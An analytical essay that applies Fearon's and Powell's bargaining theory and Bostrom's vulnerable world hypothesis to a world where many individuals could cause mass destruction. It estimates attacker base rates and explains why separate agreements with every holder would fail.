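# Bargaining when individuals can cause mass destruction

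## Bargaining under threat and the easy-nukes argument

Bargaining under threat is negotiation between parties who can hurt one another if the talks fail. Political scientists have studied it mostly in the case of war between states. Their basic result is that, because fighting harms both sides, there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to a fight. Kidnappers trade hostages for ransom for the same reason.

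That result comes from two-party models. It is much less clear what happens with thousands or millions of parties. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, centres on a thought experiment in which almost anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of ordinary materials. Society would then have to satisfy or stop every "holder", meaning any person, group or state able to cause a catastrophe by its own decision. Could a society bargain its way to safety in that world, and if not, what would it have to do?

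### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, James Fearon (1995) asked why wars recur when they harm everyone who fights them. If both sides know beforehand that fighting will destroy lives and money, why don't they agree on roughly what the war would have settled and avoid those losses?

His model has two states, A and B, in dispute over something they can divide, such as territory. Call A's share x, a number between 0 and 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war has a cost of c<sub>A</sub> to A and c<sub>B</sub> to B. War is therefore worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B. These are their reservation values, the least that each will accept rather than fight. Both sides prefer a settlement to war if x is between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>, which is called the bargaining range. Its width is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>,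 the total cost of the war.

If A and B can fight over a prize worth 100, with even odds of winning and a cost of 10 to each side, fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to either. Neither will take less than 40, so both will accept any split that gives A between 40 and 60. Fearon's own illustration sets the cost at 20, which widens the range to about 30 to 70. At a cost of 50, fighting is worth nothing to either side, so even a split of 100 to 0 leaves the side that gets nothing no worse off than war would.

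A conflict that would destroy everything the two sides are bargaining over is the costliest kind, so it should leave the widest range of deals that both prefer to fighting. Anyone who argues that bargaining breaks down as destruction gets easier has to explain why it would fail despite that range.

Fearon's result rests on fairly weak assumptions. It requires a true probability of victory, parties who are not risk-seeking, and stakes that they can divide. The costs of war must also be positive, a condition that is easy to overlook because it is nearly always true for states. Fearon notes that war is wasteful "unless states enjoy the activity of fighting for its own sake". Suppose A does enjoy it, so that the fight itself is worth 15 to A, while B still loses 10. A now wants at least 65 and B will concede at most 60, so no split suits both. Few governments enjoy fighting for its own sake,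 but a large enough population of individuals will include some people who do.

Fearon's measure of cost causes a milder version of the same problem. His c<sub>A</sub> is the cost of war to A relative to how much A cares about what is at stake, so a party that cares enormously about the issue has low costs in the model even if the war would ruin it.

### Why bargains fail anyway

There is nearly always a deal that both sides prefer to war, so a war between rational parties requires an explanation of why they didn't reach one. Fearon considers three explanations: private information, the inability to commit, and indivisible stakes.

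Private information means that one side knows how strong its army is, or how much it is willing to suffer, and the other has to guess. The more the guesser demands, the more it gains if the other side gives way, but the more likely it is to start a war. Fearon shows that when war would not hurt the guesser too much, its best demand carries some risk of war. This condition favours peace when individuals can cause mass destruction, since a party that would die in the fight has good reason to demand less. Asking the other side what it would fight over doesn't help much, because everyone has a motive to exaggerate. In July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

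Commitment problems arise even when neither side has private information. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Both would benefit from agreeing to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce the agreement, neither can trust it. Between states, the problem often comes from a change in relative power. A rising state cannot commit to keeping its demands modest once it is strong, so its declining neighbour may choose to fight now, while its odds are still decent, rather than accept the peace it would get later.

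Fearon's third explanation for war is that some stakes cannot be divided. His example is the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War. The two candidates could hardly have shared the throne. He thought this explanation logically sound but weaker than the other two, because states can usually add money or another issue to the deal.

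Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war. If the prize of 100 is all-or-nothing and a war with even odds would destroy a fifth of its value, each side can expect 40 from fighting. Each could expect 50 from a coin toss, so both would do better with a toss than a war even though the prize can't be divided. But the loser of the toss may refuse to hand over the prize and fight anyway, which is a commitment problem. Powell therefore counted only two explanations, information and commitment.

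Powell also points out that in the standard model, when fighting is costly and both sides have full information, a state always does better to appease a dissatisfied rival than to fight it, however large the concession, because it keeps what the war would have destroyed. He thinks this gives a strange reading of 1939. Britain went to war after becoming more certain that it was facing someone it was unwilling to satisfy, not because it was unsure what Hitler would settle for. Powell proposes looking at commitment problems instead, particularly large and rapid shifts in power, which can make a deal fail even when both sides have full information.

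### Leverage without strength

So far both parties have had some chance of winning. A small group with no army and no share of what society produces has no chance of winning, but it may still be able to bargain. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, said in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966) that "the power to hurt is bargaining power." He distinguished taking what you want, which requires enough strength to overcome the other side, from making someone hand it over, which requires only the ability to cause pain that they would make concessions to avoid. In one of his examples, Jewish militants in Palestine in the late 1940s could not expel the British by force but could cause enough fear and frustration through terrorism to influence British decisions.

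A simple example shows the effect in Fearon's formula. Suppose the majority holds all 100 units of a good and the group has no chance of winning any of them by force. If the group can do no damage, the majority would concede nothing to avoid a fight. If the group can destroy 30 units, it still has no chance of winning any, but the majority would rather concede up to 30 than suffer the attack. If the group could destroy everything, the majority would have reason to concede nearly everything.

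How much of this the group gets depends on who makes the offer and whether the majority believes the threat. In Fearon's model the challenger names its terms, and with full information it would demand the whole 30. In Powell's the other side makes the offer, and gives the challenger only what it could expect from fighting, which for our group is nothing. The majority may doubt the threat, because once it has refused, destroying 30 gains the group nothing and may bring a terrible punishment. A group with a reputation for carrying out its threats, or with little to lose, will do better.

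The means of destruction also cost little compared with what they can destroy. Schelling wrote in his original preface to *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026) reproduces, that people work for years to build a house that a delinquent with a box of matches can burn down in an hour. This matters little with houses, because an arsonist can burn only so many.

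### Easy nukes

Bostrom's thought experiment removes that limit. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. This difficulty is a large part of why, when Bostrom was writing, only nine states had nuclear weapons and no private group was believed ever to have had one.

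Suppose that physics had been different, and Szilard had found that arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right way would make a nuclear bomb. He could ask his colleagues to keep quiet, but to persuade them he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. He could go to President Roosevelt (as he really did, with Einstein's help) and get the government to ban nuclear physics. But the ban would leave a lot of unemployed physicists wondering about the reason for it. Some would work it out, and some of those would tell their friends. Scientists in other countries would discover the method for themselves in any case.

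The remaining option is to restrict the materials. A government couldn't ban metal, because civilization depends on it. It could ban glass and seize batteries, but bits of glass would remain scattered around for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. Bostrom expects that, meanwhile, many cities would be destroyed by nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just wanted to see what would happen. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, the survivors live without glass or electricity, under strict surveillance and with savage punishments for possessing the banned materials. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has declined so far that nobody can build another bomb.

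Bostrom concludes that we were lucky. He generalises this into the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

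In the hypothesis, devastation means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for more than a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu, but far short of extinction. Bostrom chose this threshold because he thinks a disaster this bad would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic preventive measures.

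The semi-anarchic default condition is more or less the world as it is, and he gives it three features:

- *Limited preventive policing.* States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes it.
- *Limited global governance.* The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
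- *Diverse motives.* Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a world government. Bostrom extends the idea to individuals. Even well-run countries do not prevent every murder, and they can tolerate this because one murderer usually kills few people.

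### Many weak holders and a few strong ones

Easy nukes are Bostrom's model case of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The easier such a technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to qualify. If a five-person team needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would count. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, it certainly would. A bomb that destroys one city can also devastate civilization if hundreds of strangers each set one off, acting separately and for unrelated reasons.

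In a Type-2a vulnerability, by contrast, a few powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike," a version of the Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, missile launches were hard to detect, and whoever attacked first would come through relatively unscathed. Even if neither side were mad or especially wicked, each might attack because it expected the other to.

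Both types end in ruined cities, but they pose different problems for a negotiator. The safe first strike works like Fearon's gunslinger example. If the prize is again 100, each side loses 10 in a war, and whoever strikes first wins 65% of the time, then each side expects 65 − 10 = 55 from a surprise attack. Each therefore needs at least 55 from peace not to attack, which makes 110 in total, and there is only 100 to share. Both would still much rather split the prize evenly than fight a war in which neither had the advantage of surprise, but nobody can enforce that split.

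A few states could conceivably provide this. They could dismantle the weapons and let inspectors in, and Bostrom proposes a global institution strong enough to make sure they do. It would also help if even a couple of governments came to feel about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom is not very hopeful, because decades of effort during and after the Cold War produced only limited disarmament. Still, there are few parties, the negotiators know who they are, and all of them want to survive.

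None of that has to hold for a Type-1 vulnerability. If only a handful of actors can launch a nuclear first strike, and one in a million such actors would choose to, we can probably relax. But the same rate is alarming when whole populations gain that ability.

### The argument in premises

The easy-nukes case and bargaining theory together give the following argument, in which a "separate agreement" means a settlement negotiated with one holder, on that holder's own terms.

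1. Very many people become able to cause a catastrophe.
2. A few of them would do so whatever anyone offered them.
3. Society cannot reach and keep separate agreements with all the rest.
4. So safety requires either satisfying nearly everyone or preventing nearly every attempt.

Bostrom argues that a future invention might well make (1) true, and he also argues for (2). He argues for the second half of (4) as well, since he thinks that only extremely effective preventive policing offers a general way to stabilize a Type-1 vulnerability. He does not argue for (3), the bargaining premise. He considers many other responses, such as secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and changing people's preferences, but not paying off the holders. Support for (3) has to come from work like Fearon's and Powell's on why parties fail to keep bargains that would suit them.

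Premise (2) answers the puzzle about total destruction, at least for the people it covers. A wide bargaining range helps only if there is some offer each party would accept. Schelling observed that coercion works when the other side's pain gives us little satisfaction compared with what they can do for us, and that if hurting them were our greatest delight, we would just do it. A holder whose greatest delight is hurting others is the A who enjoys the fight, and he would value the explosion more than any concession society could make.

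But not everyone on Bostrom's list of likely bombers fits premise (2). The list includes people driven by ideological hatred, delusion or revenge, but also "some extortion plot", and extortionists plainly have terms they would accept. Some of the people with grievances may too. This matters little for Bostrom's purposes, because he is counting explosions, but it matters a lot for a theory of bargaining. Extortionists belong under premise (3), because the obstacle to a deal with them is the difficulty of making it binding for one holder after another. The more people on the list who would accept a deal, the more the argument depends on premise (3).

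Whether satisfying "nearly" all holders is enough in (4) also depends on how much damage one attack can do. If each attack destroys one city, a society that satisfied almost all of its holders might lose a few cities and survive. But one unsatisfied holder is too many when a single release of a pathogen can kill billions. The two halves of (4) are therefore real alternatives only for technologies where society can survive a few attacks. For either kind of technology, (4) assumes that society has no good way to limit the damage once someone has launched an attack. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability closes when protective technology becomes good enough and cheap enough, though he suspects this may never happen for nuclear weapons.

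## How many people could do it, and how many would

Premise (1) is that very many people will become able to cause a catastrophe, and premise (2) is that a few of them would do it whatever anyone offered. Nobody knows how many people would be in either group for a technology that doesn't exist yet. But we can work out how rare the people who would do it must be for it to be safe that very many people could, and compare that with how often people have tried to kill strangers with the weapons they already had.

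### The cost curve

The number of holders grows as the money, skill and time needed for a catastrophe fall. The cost curve describes how fast it grows.

The political scientist Morton Kaplan described the extreme case in *System and Process in International Politics* (1957). In the "unit veto" system, one of his six models of world politics, any actor, however small and weak, can destroy any other before being destroyed itself. The economist Kenneth Boulding reviewed the book in *Theoretical systems and political realities* and guessed that the prospect of even the smallest nations having hydrogen bombs had inspired the model. He wrote that no such system had ever existed among states, but that the Colt revolver had apparently produced something like it among individuals in the Wild West.

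Boulding's comparison leaves out how much damage each actor can do. A revolver lets its owner threaten a few people at a time, and a society can survive that even if nearly everyone owns a revolver. In 1997, the economist and game theorist Martin Shubik asked how many people a small group could kill. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) cites him for the point that small groups have had access to extremely destructive weapons only in the modern era.

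For most of history the deadliest weapons were also the most expensive. Nathan Myhrvold (2013), in *Strategic Terrorism*, traces this from bronze swords through steel ones, which needed better furnaces and more skill, to the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and cost more than $2 billion, or over $26 billion in 2013 dollars. Because of this expense, few people controlled such weapons, and each was responsible for a large state that would suffer the reprisal if he used them.

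Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argues that both protections are disappearing. He thinks the cost of killing huge numbers of people has fallen by many orders of magnitude within a generation, mostly because of molecular biology, and that one person might now be able to make a weapon worse than a nuclear bomb.

The direction of this trend is easier to believe than Myhrvold's dates. He wrote in 2013 that an optimist might expect another decade to pass before terrorists set off a nuclear bomb in an American city, and that decade has passed without one. No one has killed millions with a home-made pathogen either, although by his account the means have been within reach for years. Either the means were harder to get than he thought, or very few people wanted to use them. We can't tell which from the absence of attacks, so we have to estimate separately how many people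 could carry one out and how many would.

### Ease against destructiveness

How many holders count as "very many" depends on what each can do. Rough numbers show how much this matters in the cases Bostrom compares.

If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, that is about 8,000 people worldwide. In the "very easy nukes" version of the thought experiment, anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. All 8,000 would then have the means, and they would very likely destroy hundreds of cities.

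In the "moderately easy nukes" scenario, a team of five needs a year to build one small bomb. The 8,000 could form at most 1,600 teams, and only if they all found one another, had the necessary skills and kept going for a year without anyone informing on them. Perhaps a few dozen teams would succeed, too few to destroy most cities. In the "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, the same effort produces a pathogen instead of a bomb. The same few dozen teams might succeed, but a single pathogen could kill billions. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. He notes that two well-resourced groups, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, sought nuclear and biological weapons.

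### Sotos's model

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, built a single model of how many people have the means to cause mass destruction and how willing they are to use it. He wanted to know why we hear nothing from alien civilizations, but his model applies equally well to ours.

Suppose E actors each control a weapon that is certain to end civilization if used. Each actor, independently of the others, has a probability P of using it in any given year, whether through hatred, folly or accident. Civilization survives a year only if none of the actors uses their weapon, which has probability (1 − P)<sup>E</sup>. The probability that it survives y years is (1 − P)<sup>Ey</sup>.

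When P is small, E × P is roughly the number of uses to expect each year. If E × P is 0.01, we should expect about one use per century. Sotos shows that the average lifespan of a civilization is less than 1/(E × P) years, and that half of all civilizations will have ended after about 0.7/(E × P) years. Since only the product matters, multiplying the number of holders by 100 has the same effect as making every existing holder 100 times more likely to use the technology.

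Sotos puts E at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, P for each leader can be no more than 0.00035, or about 1 in 2,900 a year. To see how biotechnology might change E, he searched a medical research database for articles on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million different author names, about 180,000 of which appeared on five or more articles.

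If a few new inventions gave 10,000 people the means to end civilization, and each had a 1 in 10 million chance of using it in a year, the accumulated risk would reach 1 per cent in about ten years. Sotos also imagines a future in which hospitals employ a million people to write custom viruses for cancer patients. If their work gave them all the means to end civilization, each person's chance of using it in a year would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk to 1 per cent over ten years. He suspects this may be impossible, given human nature.

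These are illustrations more than forecasts. Writing papers about genetic techniques doesn't make anyone able to end civilization, and Sotos says that far fewer people engineer organisms. His 180,000 people are a pool from which holders might come. But keeping E constant makes the results too optimistic. If E grows by 1 per cent a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190.

The result also depends on whether one measures the survival of civilization or of the species. Sotos describes an earlier model, by J. Cooper (2013), in which each of 10 billion people has a 1 in 10 million chance every year of releasing a disease that kills about half of everyone. Those odds imply about 1,000 releases in the first year, which would end civilization almost at once. Yet humanity lasts 8,000 years on average before its numbers drop below 4,000, mainly because a small population contains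 few attackers.

### A target of 1 per cent per century

Suppose society will accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per century. That allows about 0.0001 catastrophes a year, or one every 10,000 years on average. Dividing that rate by the number of holders gives the highest acceptable P, the chance that a given holder causes a catastrophe in a given year.

| Number of holders | Highest yearly chance for each |
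|---|---|
| 9 (as many as there are nuclear-armed states) | 1 in 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 180,000 | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 80 trillion |

It is far from obvious that nine governments could each keep the risk down to 1 in 90,000, but they have chains of command and a lot to lose, and other governments watch them closely. With a million holders, the required risk of 1 in 10 billion each is too low for anyone to check. A group that size could go a century without an incident and still be many times too dangerous.

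The table assumes that a single attack is a catastrophe, as with the pathogen. If a catastrophe takes hundreds of attacks close together, as with bombs that each destroy one city, society can still meet the target when each holder is much more likely to attack.

### Who would act, and whom an offer could move

P covers people with very different reasons for acting. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual includes only some of them, because many disasters would come from people who don't want to destroy anything.

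Some people with grievances have terms they would accept, as extortionists do. In the 1980s a bioterrorism campaign called "Dark Harvest" pressed the British government to clean up Gruinard Island, which the government had contaminated with anthrax in wartime experiments. The essay *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, on Gwern Branwen's website, counts this as successful coercion. The clean-up cost about $688,000 in 1986 money, a small sum compared with the cost of an anthrax attack.

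But many grievances have no such remedy. Nobody can give a man back his dead brother, and some people who make political demands seem to want something else. A companion essay, *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, notes that terrorist organizations tend to reject compromises that offer significant concessions, and to continue their campaigns after governments have addressed their stated complaints. It adds that they generally attack anonymously, so the government doesn't know whom to concede to. This evidence is about organizations, whose members may stay for the companionship, and may not hold for an individual with one specific complaint. Still, it suggests that concessions would placate fewer aggrieved people than their demands imply.

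An offer would do little to dissuade seriously deluded people, because it would have to make sense within their delusion. It would not dissuade a nihilist who wants destruction for its own sake.

Careless people don't intend harm, so they have no threat to give up, and promising them money if nothing goes wrong adds little to their existing motive to avoid an accident. Society could instead pay them to give up the dangerous equipment or to work under supervision.

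Some well-meaning people also misjudge the consequences of their actions. Investigators attributed the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 to a lone bioweapons scientist. According to Myhrvold, the scientist wanted to publicize the danger of a biological attack and raise money for his vaccine research. The letters warned their recipients about anthrax and told them to seek treatment. But spores leaked and contaminated other mail, and someone died in Connecticut although the letters had gone to Manhattan and Washington.

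Having many such people makes things worse even if each is sensible. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. Suppose several people can each take some step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each will do it only if they believe it would be good on balance. If it would in fact be bad, one mistaken person is enough for it to happen. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing it would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

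If each person has a 1 per cent chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of N people makes it is 1 − 0.99<sup>N</sup>. That is about 10 per cent for ten people, 63 per cent for 100 and 99 per cent for 500. This assumes that they judge independently. If they talk to each other, they may correct the mistake or all come to share it.

Money is irrelevant to these people because they think they are doing good. The three authors recommend that people in this position give more weight to what the others think. In the easy-nukes story, someone who opposes the ban on nuclear physics may publish the secret to show that the ban is useless. He doesn't blow anything up himself, but people who learn the secret from him might.

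### One person in a million

Bostrom guesses that more than one in a million people belong to the "apocalyptic residual", those whom no threat of punishment would deter from causing mass destruction. He gives no data for this, but argues that human character varies so much that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some people would choose it, especially after someone else has done it.

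His figure is a share of the population, while the target is a rate per year. To compare them, suppose that an undeterrable person acts once in 50 years of adult life. A million holders would include one such person on average and cause about 0.02 attacks a year, which is 200 times the target. For a million holders to meet the target, the undeterrable share would have to fall by a factor of more than 200, to below one person in 200 million.

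Is one in a million realistic? Mueller and Stewart's *Terrorism and Bathtubs* makes the best-known case that people overstate this kind of danger. It concludes that terrorism is rare outside war zones largely because "terrorists don't exist there". Islamist terrorists killed about six people a year in the United States between the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the end of 2017, far fewer than drowned in bathtubs. Mueller and Stewart count 124 plots over that period. The authorities broke up 97 of them, and only ten of the 27 that went ahead in some form killed anyone. The plotters were mostly naive and disorganized, and Mueller and Stewart estimate that even without the arrests, the toll might have been 12 to 18 deaths a year.

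They also collect some alarming forecasts that failed. In 2004 Graham Allison of Harvard judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America more likely than not within a decade. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 per cent a year, which implies 91 per cent over the eleven years to 2018. These failures are a reason to doubt confident predictions, including Myhrvold's. But they are weak evidence about premise (2), because a terrorist who wanted a bomb would have needed closely guarded material, corrupt collaborators and skilled technicians, none of which easy nukes would require.

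The plots are better evidence because, as Mueller and Stewart note, any determined person could have carried out a simple attack all along. Security measures may have deterred terrorists from attacking airliners and military bases, but no country can guard every shopping mall. If people rarely attack even when it's easy, few people want to.

This does seem to show that such people are rare, but they may not be rare enough. The table below converts several counts into yearly rates per million people, assuming an American population of about 300 million. Mueller and Stewart put deaths from mass public shootings, excluding terrorism, at 433 from 1999 to 2013. If each shooting killed at least four people, as the usual definition requires, there were at most 108 shootings.

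| Evidence | Attacks per year per million people | Multiple of the target with a million holders |
|---|---|---|
| One undeterrable person in a million, acting once in 50 years | 0.02 | 200 |
| American mass public shootings | at most 0.024 | at most 240 |
| All 124 Islamist plots | 0.025 | 250 |
| The 27 plots that went ahead | 0.0055 | 55 |
| The ten that killed anyone | 0.002 | 20 |

Bostrom's guess is about as high as the rate at which Americans have carried out mass shootings or plotted Islamist attacks. Even the lowest count, which leaves out every attacker who failed or was caught, is 20 times too high if a million people are able to cause mass destruction.

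The obvious weakness in this comparison is that people who kill a dozen strangers don't necessarily want to kill millions. If only one in 20 of the successful attackers would have used a weapon that could end civilization, the last row would just meet the target. *Terrorism Is Not Effective* gives some reason to think the proportion is low. It argues that people who set out to kill rarely choose the most effective means available, which suggests that maximizing deaths isn't their main goal.

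But the same essay describes killers who hardly planned. In 1982 Woo Bum-kon, a South Korean with access to police grenades, got drunk after an argument with his girlfriend and killed at least 56 people. It's hard to say whether a man in that state would have held back from destroying a city if the means had been at hand.

Clauset and colleagues studied a database of more than 28,000 terrorist attacks between 1968 and June 2006, of which 10,878 killed or injured someone. They found that deaths follow a power law once an attack kills about a dozen people, which means that each tenfold increase in deaths makes attacks rarer by the same factor. Their estimate implies a factor of about 24.

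Mueller and Stewart call the attacks of 11 September an aberration. Clauset and colleagues disagree, at least statistically, because the biggest attacks fit the same curve as the smaller ones. Their curve implies about 0.3 attacks as deadly as the one on New York over the whole period, so one such attack was unlikely but not extraordinary. But if the curve is extended to attacks that kill a million people, it implies only about one every 400,000 years, a rate far below the target.

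That is very comforting only if future attackers have to use the same weapons, because the curve describes attacks made mostly with guns and explosives, and its slope depends on the weapon. For chemical and biological attacks, an event with ten times as many casualties was only about three times rarer. This slope is very uncertain because there were just 19 such attacks and the casualty count for the largest is too high. Still, one would expect this sort of change if weapons became more powerful.

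The data count against any claim that the danger had already arrived by 2006. Severe attacks came about a week apart on average between 1977 and 1997 and about five days apart afterwards, a difference well within normal variation. If the cost of mass killing had fallen sharply, as Myhrvold believes, terrorists hadn't yet taken much advantage of it.

### Whether will and skill coincide

The figures so far are calculated as if holders were a random sample of the population. Real holders might be much less dangerous. Anyone who can engineer a virus has spent years studying and working with colleagues, which people who want to destroy the world are probably bad at. The number of people with both the will and the skill could therefore be close to zero.

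A lot of evidence supports this objection. Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists, hundreds of tons of raw materials and a Russian military helicopter. According to Myhrvold, it reportedly released anthrax and botulinum toxin in Tokyo on four occasions and hurt nobody. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed only 12 people because the group botched the distribution. Anders Breivik spent months preparing a bomb that killed eight people in Norway in 2011, then killed 69 more in a mass shooting.

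Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium reports a search for weapons that would let one person kill thousands. The search found that the death toll stays in the hundreds, whether the killer uses old methods like fire and poison or new ones like drones. Kelly admits that this was not proper research, but the record of lone killers is consistent with the finding.

Suppose the 180,000 authors in Sotos's search really could end civilization, but their training and careers made them 100 times less likely than average to belong to the residual. Each author's chance of belonging to it would be one in 100 million instead of one in a million, and the expected number of undeterrable holders would be 0.0018. If each such holder attacked once every 50 years, there would be 0.000036 attacks a year, about a third of the target. So if the objection is right, even 180,000 expert holders could be safe enough.

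The objection weakens as the means become easier to acquire. Anything that replaces years of training, such as a kit, a manual or an AI system, adds holders and removes the filter that made the earlier holders safe. Suppose the means become easy enough for 10 million people, who are only ten times less likely than average to want destruction. There would then be, on average, one undeterrable holder and 0.02 attacks a year. The risk would be more than 500 times higher, with only about 56 times as many holders.

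The filter also fails against someone who studies in order to destroy. Sotos observes that a single such person reduces the model's survival time to zero. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", had a doctorate in mathematics and posted bombs for nearly two decades. He killed only three people, partly because he opposed advanced technology and wouldn't use it. Myhrvold fears a future Kaczynski who is trained in genetics and willing to use it. Such people have so far been extremely rare, but that is hard to rely on if enough people have the means to cause mass destruction.

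### Copycats and common restraints

Sotos assumes that holders act independently, but real people imitate each other and respond to the same events. Clauset and colleagues found that severe attacks cluster in time. The person who first put needles in Australian strawberries in 2018 may have planted only a few, with copycats planting the rest. Bostrom likewise expects that the first attack with an easy nuke would give other people the idea.

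The effect of clustering depends on how many attacks society can survive. The expected number of attacks is still E × P, but the quiet periods between clusters are longer. If a single attack would end civilization, this helps a little, because the later attacks in a cluster can do no further damage. But with 0.02 attacks expected a year, they would have to come in groups of 200 on average to meet the target. If each attack destroys one city, clustering makes things worse, because a country might recover from losing one city every ten years but not from losing twenty in a month.

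This calculation also understates the harm from imitation. Some copycats would never have acted without an example, so imitation raises P as well as changing how attacks are distributed.

More hopefully, P could be far lower than the record of mass shootings suggests if nearly all holders share a restraining influence, such as a profession with a strong taboo or a country that treats them well. This would reduce the number of extortionists, careless workers and people with grievances, but it would do much less about people in the apocalyptic residual, because they are the people such influences have failed to reach.

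## Why separate agreements with every holder fail

Nobody can buy off the apocalyptic residual, so premise (3) is about everyone else: extortionists, people with a grievance that someone could remedy, and people who would give up dangerous equipment for a fair price. The premise is that society can't reach and keep a separate agreement with all of them. This seems too pessimistic for nine nuclear-armed states, since some of them have made deals and kept them for decades. Whether it is true for a million individuals depends on which difficulties get worse as the number grows.

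Paperwork is not the main reason separate agreements with every holder fail. If an official could settle terms with one holder in a day, about 4,500 officials could settle with a million holders in a year, and a large country's tax office employs many times that number.

### Finding the holders

The officials would need to know who the holders are. A nuclear-armed state is hard to overlook, but someone who has learned to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery looks like anyone else. An extortionist will get in touch, though perhaps not under his own name. A man with a grievance who hasn't decided whether to act has good reason to keep quiet, because admitting what he can do may bring the police. And if officials pay people who say they are holders, others will falsely claim to be holders too. A holder could prove his claim by setting off a bomb, but the agreements are meant to prevent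 that.

If the technology becomes so easy that everyone is a holder, officials can use a census as their list. But they still won't know which of the eight billion people on it would do harm without an agreement.

The officials would also have to be very thorough. Suppose that one holder in 10,000 would attack about once in 50 years unless somebody met his terms. A million holders would include 100 such people, who would together carry out two attacks a year if nobody met their terms. If a single attack is a catastrophe, a target of 1 per cent per century allows only one attack every 10,000 years. The officials could therefore fail with each of the 100 only one time in 20,000, compared with one time in 200 if there were just one such person in the world.

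### Prices that only the holder knows

Once the officials have found a holder, they need to know the least he would accept, and he has good reason to overstate it. In Fearon's two-party model, such private information creates some risk of war. With many parties, it can make agreement almost impossible.

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, people should agree to any change that benefits them as a group, because those who gain can compensate those who lose. But Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a group that can adopt a proposal only if every member agrees. Each member privately knows what the proposal is worth to him, which may be a positive or negative amount, and his value reveals nothing about anyone else's. They proved that under very mild conditions, the probability that the group adopts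 a beneficial proposal goes to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that the proposal is beneficial overall.

*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) gives an example that helps explain why separate agreements fail. On average, three quarters of a group would each gain 1 unit from a change, and the other quarter would each lose 1. If everyone is honest, each gainer can pay a third of a unit, which is enough to compensate the losers in full and leaves each gainer two thirds of a unit better off.

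But a gainer who pretends to be a loser receives 1 instead of paying a third, so he ends up with 2 if the change still goes ahead. His only reason to be honest is that the lie might defeat the proposal. That risk is serious in a group of four, where one lie makes the gains and losses look equal. In a group of a million, one lie makes almost no difference to the decision, so everyone has reason to lie and the officials can't tell whom to compensate. Lehrer and Neeman show that if there is a limit to what anyone can pay, the probability of a yes in this example has an upper bound that falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size. Making the group 100 times larger cuts the bound to a tenth.

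Their general theorem covers a wider range of preferences than Mailath and Postlewaite's, and it allows people to know something about their neighbours' values. But it applies only to procedures in which it doesn't matter who gave which answer, and which work in much the same way in large groups of different sizes. As the group grows, both the decision and the payments stop depending on what its members want. A very large group must therefore either leave things as they are or impose the change on some people who lose by it.

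In their theorem, Lehrer and Neeman assume that, before any compensation, some kinds of people would gain from the change and others would lose. If everyone would gain, they point out, everyone will support it. So if the only alternative to a settlement is a catastrophe that kills the holders too, all those who want to live will prefer any settlement, however many holders there are. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a million holders could never agree to spare the world.

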